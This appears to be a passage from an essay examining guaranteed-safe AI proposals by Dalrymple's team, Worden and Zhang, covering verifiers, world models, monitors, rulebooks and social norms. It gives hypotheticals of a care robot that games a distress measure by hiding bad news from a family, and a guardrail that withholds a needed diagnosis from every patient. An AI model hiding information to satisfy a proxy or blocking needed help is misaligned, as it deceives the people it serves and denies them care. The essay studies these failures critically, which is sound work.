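Suppose a robot carries hot tea across a room. The verifier would have to show that the risk of scalding Mara stays below $p$ whether she stands still, steps back or turns round suddenly. If three people can each do one of five things at four successive moments, there are $5^{12}$ combinations, or about 244 million. A verifier can handle many of them together, for example by proving that nobody can reach the cup from beyond a certain distance.

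$H$ is difficult to choose. If it includes everything Mara could physically do, such as throwing herself at the robot, the verifier will reject every plan that goes near her. But the guarantee won't cover the day she trips if $H$ includes only what people normally do. Engineers can find a reasonable compromise for movement, because people can run only so fast. The method suits a robot carrying a teacup far better than a chatbot that gives advice, because it is much harder to set limits on what a person might come to believe after an hour's conversation, or what she might then do.

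The guarantee also weakens if the world model is wrong. If the model errs with probability at most $\varepsilon$ at each step, a plan that the verifier has proved safe for $n$ steps will actually be safe with probability at least $(1-\varepsilon)^n$. For $\varepsilon = 0.001$, this bound is 90 per cent over 100 steps but only 37 per cent over 1,000. Dalrymple's team therefore suggest approving a system for a limited period, after which it has to pass verification again or switch to a safe mode. They also want monitors that detect when the world model's assumptions fail, and a simpler backup system that can take over.

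Nobody knows $\varepsilon$ for people, and the system itself may change it. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* mentions that drivers might become more aggressive around self-driving cars once they get used to them. Engineers already have hand-built models for aircraft controllers and some self-driving cars, whose surroundings they know or can control. The paper's examples of a household robot and a medical adviser sketch what a guarantee would need, and nobody has tested them.

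### Objections to fixed social rules

Designers can take the laws of physics from a textbook, but Worden concedes that social life has no equivalent. He writes that theories of society have fuzzy limits, rarely follow from a few clear assumptions, and mostly don't predict what people will do. He calls a model of the social world "a daunting research challenge". This is a serious problem for his argument, because engineers could prove that the guardrail applies its social model correctly without any assurance that the model is true.

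His reply is that the guardrail can assign broad probabilities to what might happen and block anything too risky. The set $H$ serves a similar purpose. Both replies work if blocking an output is harmless, but it often isn't. Suppose a guardrail can establish only that a frank diagnosis would badly distress between 0 and 20 per cent of patients, and its limit is 1 per cent. It will withhold the diagnosis from everyone, including those who need it to seek treatment.

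Dalrymple and colleagues also argue that every approach to safety relies on assumptions about the world, and that an explicit model at least lets outsiders examine them. This is a good answer to critics who prefer testing alone. They also reply that if an AI system is capable enough to be a serious danger, then sufficiently accurate world models must be possible. This reply is weaker, because the accurate model might exist only inside the dangerous system, in a form that no verifier can use.

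Norms also differ between places and change over time, and two norms can conflict in a single scene. A care robot should normally knock and wait before entering a bedroom, but not when it has just heard someone fall. Under Zhang's principle of contingent causality, models should take such context into account. For self-driving cars, Dalrymple's team describe a "rulebook" in which some rules take priority over others, so that avoiding a collision can outrank staying in lane. A rulebook is also easier to revise than a norm spread across a network's weights. But someone has to decide which rules take priority, and people who agree on the rules may still disagree about their order.

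Worden wants governments to define safety criteria and require certificates, and he points to taxation as evidence that states can control large companies despite their differences. Dalrymple's team say that collective deliberation should ideally decide which risks are acceptable. Neither proposal explains what to do when deliberation ends in disagreement, for instance over whether a robot may lie to a confused patient to calm her. Leaving norms to learning still involves a choice, because a network trained on text or video absorbs the habits of whoever produced it. Zhang and colleagues warn that the available data can carry cultural biases. With a written rule, people can at least see what the designer chose and object to it.

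A fixed rule can also make a mistake permanent. For example, a network that must conserve energy can't learn about friction. The danger is greater if a capable system pursues a measurable substitute for what people want. A robot that must keep distress low, and measures it by raised voices, might learn to keep bad news from the family. Dalrymple's team recognise this problem, known as Goodhart's law, and conclude that a specification for a powerful system may need to be very accurate.

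Temporary approval and regular revision reduce the danger. Worden compares the process to car safety standards, which took many years to develop. The monitors help less because they detect false predictions, and a bad norm may not produce any. Suppose a care robot has a rule to tell a woman's children whenever she leaves the house. Its world model may correctly predict that she will go out, that the children will phone and that she will eventually stop going out. The monitors would then raise no alarm, and the rule would stay in force until somebody asked her what she thought of it.
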